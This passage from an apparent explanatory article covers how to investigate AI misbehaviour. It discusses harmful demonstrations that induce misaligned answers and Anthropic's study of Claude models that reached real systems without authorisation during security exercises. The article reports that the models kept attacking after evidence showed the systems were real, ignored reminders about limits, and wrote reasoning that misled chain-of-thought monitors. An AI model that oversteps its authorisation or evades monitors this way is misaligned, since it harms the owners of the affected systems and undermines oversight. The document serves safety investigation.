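| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that style | 68.0% |

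When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length, the instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model told to continue bad advice would give more of it. That makes the result less surprising, but an operator would still want to know that eight financial examples can change a model's answer to a question about loneliness.

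The effect did not replicate consistently across models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 percentage points on finance, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 demonstrations; they mostly refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight demonstrations and weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased. The clearest cases are in closed models, where outside researchers can't recompute the activations.

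### Tracing a decision to its context

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to immediate safety problems, including the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions".

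Anthropic published one such investigation in 2026, into four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The investigators used four methods to study three of the incidents in depth.

- They read the actions and the reasoning that the model wrote before each one.
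- They stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation.
- They used interpretability tools to look for differences between the model's activations and its written statements.
- They edited the transcript and ran the model again from that point, many times, to see whether it still took the same action. This is called resampling.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence against this, the investigators showed each tool result to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original session, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the context.

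The investigators then used resampling to test whether the model's stated belief explained its behaviour. They added evidence that the systems were real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

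In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model must not touch systems outside the exercise. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier actions gave it momentum to continue, which may also have biased how it interpreted new evidence.

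Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly, but it could not find a single root cause in their training. The investigation therefore explains more about which parts of the context affected the models' decisions than about why training produced models that respond to context this way.

The method has limits. A language model invented the tool results for longer resampled runs, and these may not have matched what the real tools would have returned. Most of the transcript stayed in place, so some misbehaviour may have continued what was already there. Anthropic also relied on language models to grade the results and was investigating its own products, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

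### What a record needs to contain

The operator doesn't need to store the activations, which take up far more space than the tokens. For a full GPT-3 window, the token IDs take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each, while the cached keys and values would take up nearly 10 gigabytes at two bytes per number. An investigator needs more than the tokens to rerun the session and test other contexts.

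| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens, including written reasoning and the markers for each speaker | With an instruction to continue, Grok gave misaligned answers in 35.2% of cases when harmful financial advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but in under 2% when it appeared as tool results |
| System prompt | In Liu and colleagues' tests, a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence lowered misalignment from between 40% and 56% to 0 of 105 answers in each test |
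| Model version | The public name of a closed model may later refer to different weights |
| Complete tool results | A web page or database may have changed since, and an invented replacement may change the model's behaviour |
| Sampling settings | They determine how often the model takes an unlikely action |
| Every version of a shortened context | Long sessions often replace older text with a summary, and the model then continues from the summary |

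The last item made a difference in the Mythos 5 session. Before its context was shortened for the second time, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm when investigators asked. Immediately afterwards, it did so in about 40% of answers. Someone reading a transcript without the summary could not explain this jump.

Sampling settings matter because language models usually choose their next token at random, according to its probability. The main setting is the temperature $T$, which divides the model's scores $z_i$ before the softmax:

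$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the model chooses between continuing and stopping, and the score for stopping is lower by 2. It stops 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2% of the time at 0.5. An investigator who resamples at the wrong temperature could therefore misjudge how typical the original decision was.

Even with the right settings, one transcript shows only one possible outcome. Another model in Anthropic's investigation stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most resampled runs, so its restraint may have been luck. Estimating a rate near 45% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 95 independent runs. Reusing the original random seed would help to reproduce the original run, but investigators need different seeds to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

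For closed models, Liu and colleagues kept the access dates, the raw outputs and a hash of each prompt (a short code used to detect changes to the text). Others can use these records to check the analysis, but once the provider withdraws a model, they can repeat the experiment only if the provider has kept the old weights.

### When reading the transcript is enough

An obvious objection is that an investigator can often just read the prompt and the model's written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind advise researchers to start with simple methods, namely prompting, probing and reading the written reasoning, and to add complexity only once these have failed.

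Part of Anthropic's investigation supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. The resampling results were consistent with this explanation, as the model attacked much less often after the investigators added clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic also says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

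A model's written reasoning can mislead both investigators and automated monitors, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's first report relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and described the incidents it covered as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs on that basis. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning, they caught the other two incidents it had studied in depth but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

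Reading the prompt has similar limits. A request to format an answer as a Python string looks harmless, and eight financial demonstrations contain no sign that they will affect Gemini but not GPT-5.5. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models reason more internally. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

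Not every investigation needs to analyse activations. In the Mythos 5 case, the interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state. The clearest results came from showing evidence to fresh copies of the model and rerunning edited transcripts. Both methods can measure the model's actions as well as its stated reasons, so they remain useful when it writes little or gives a misleading account.
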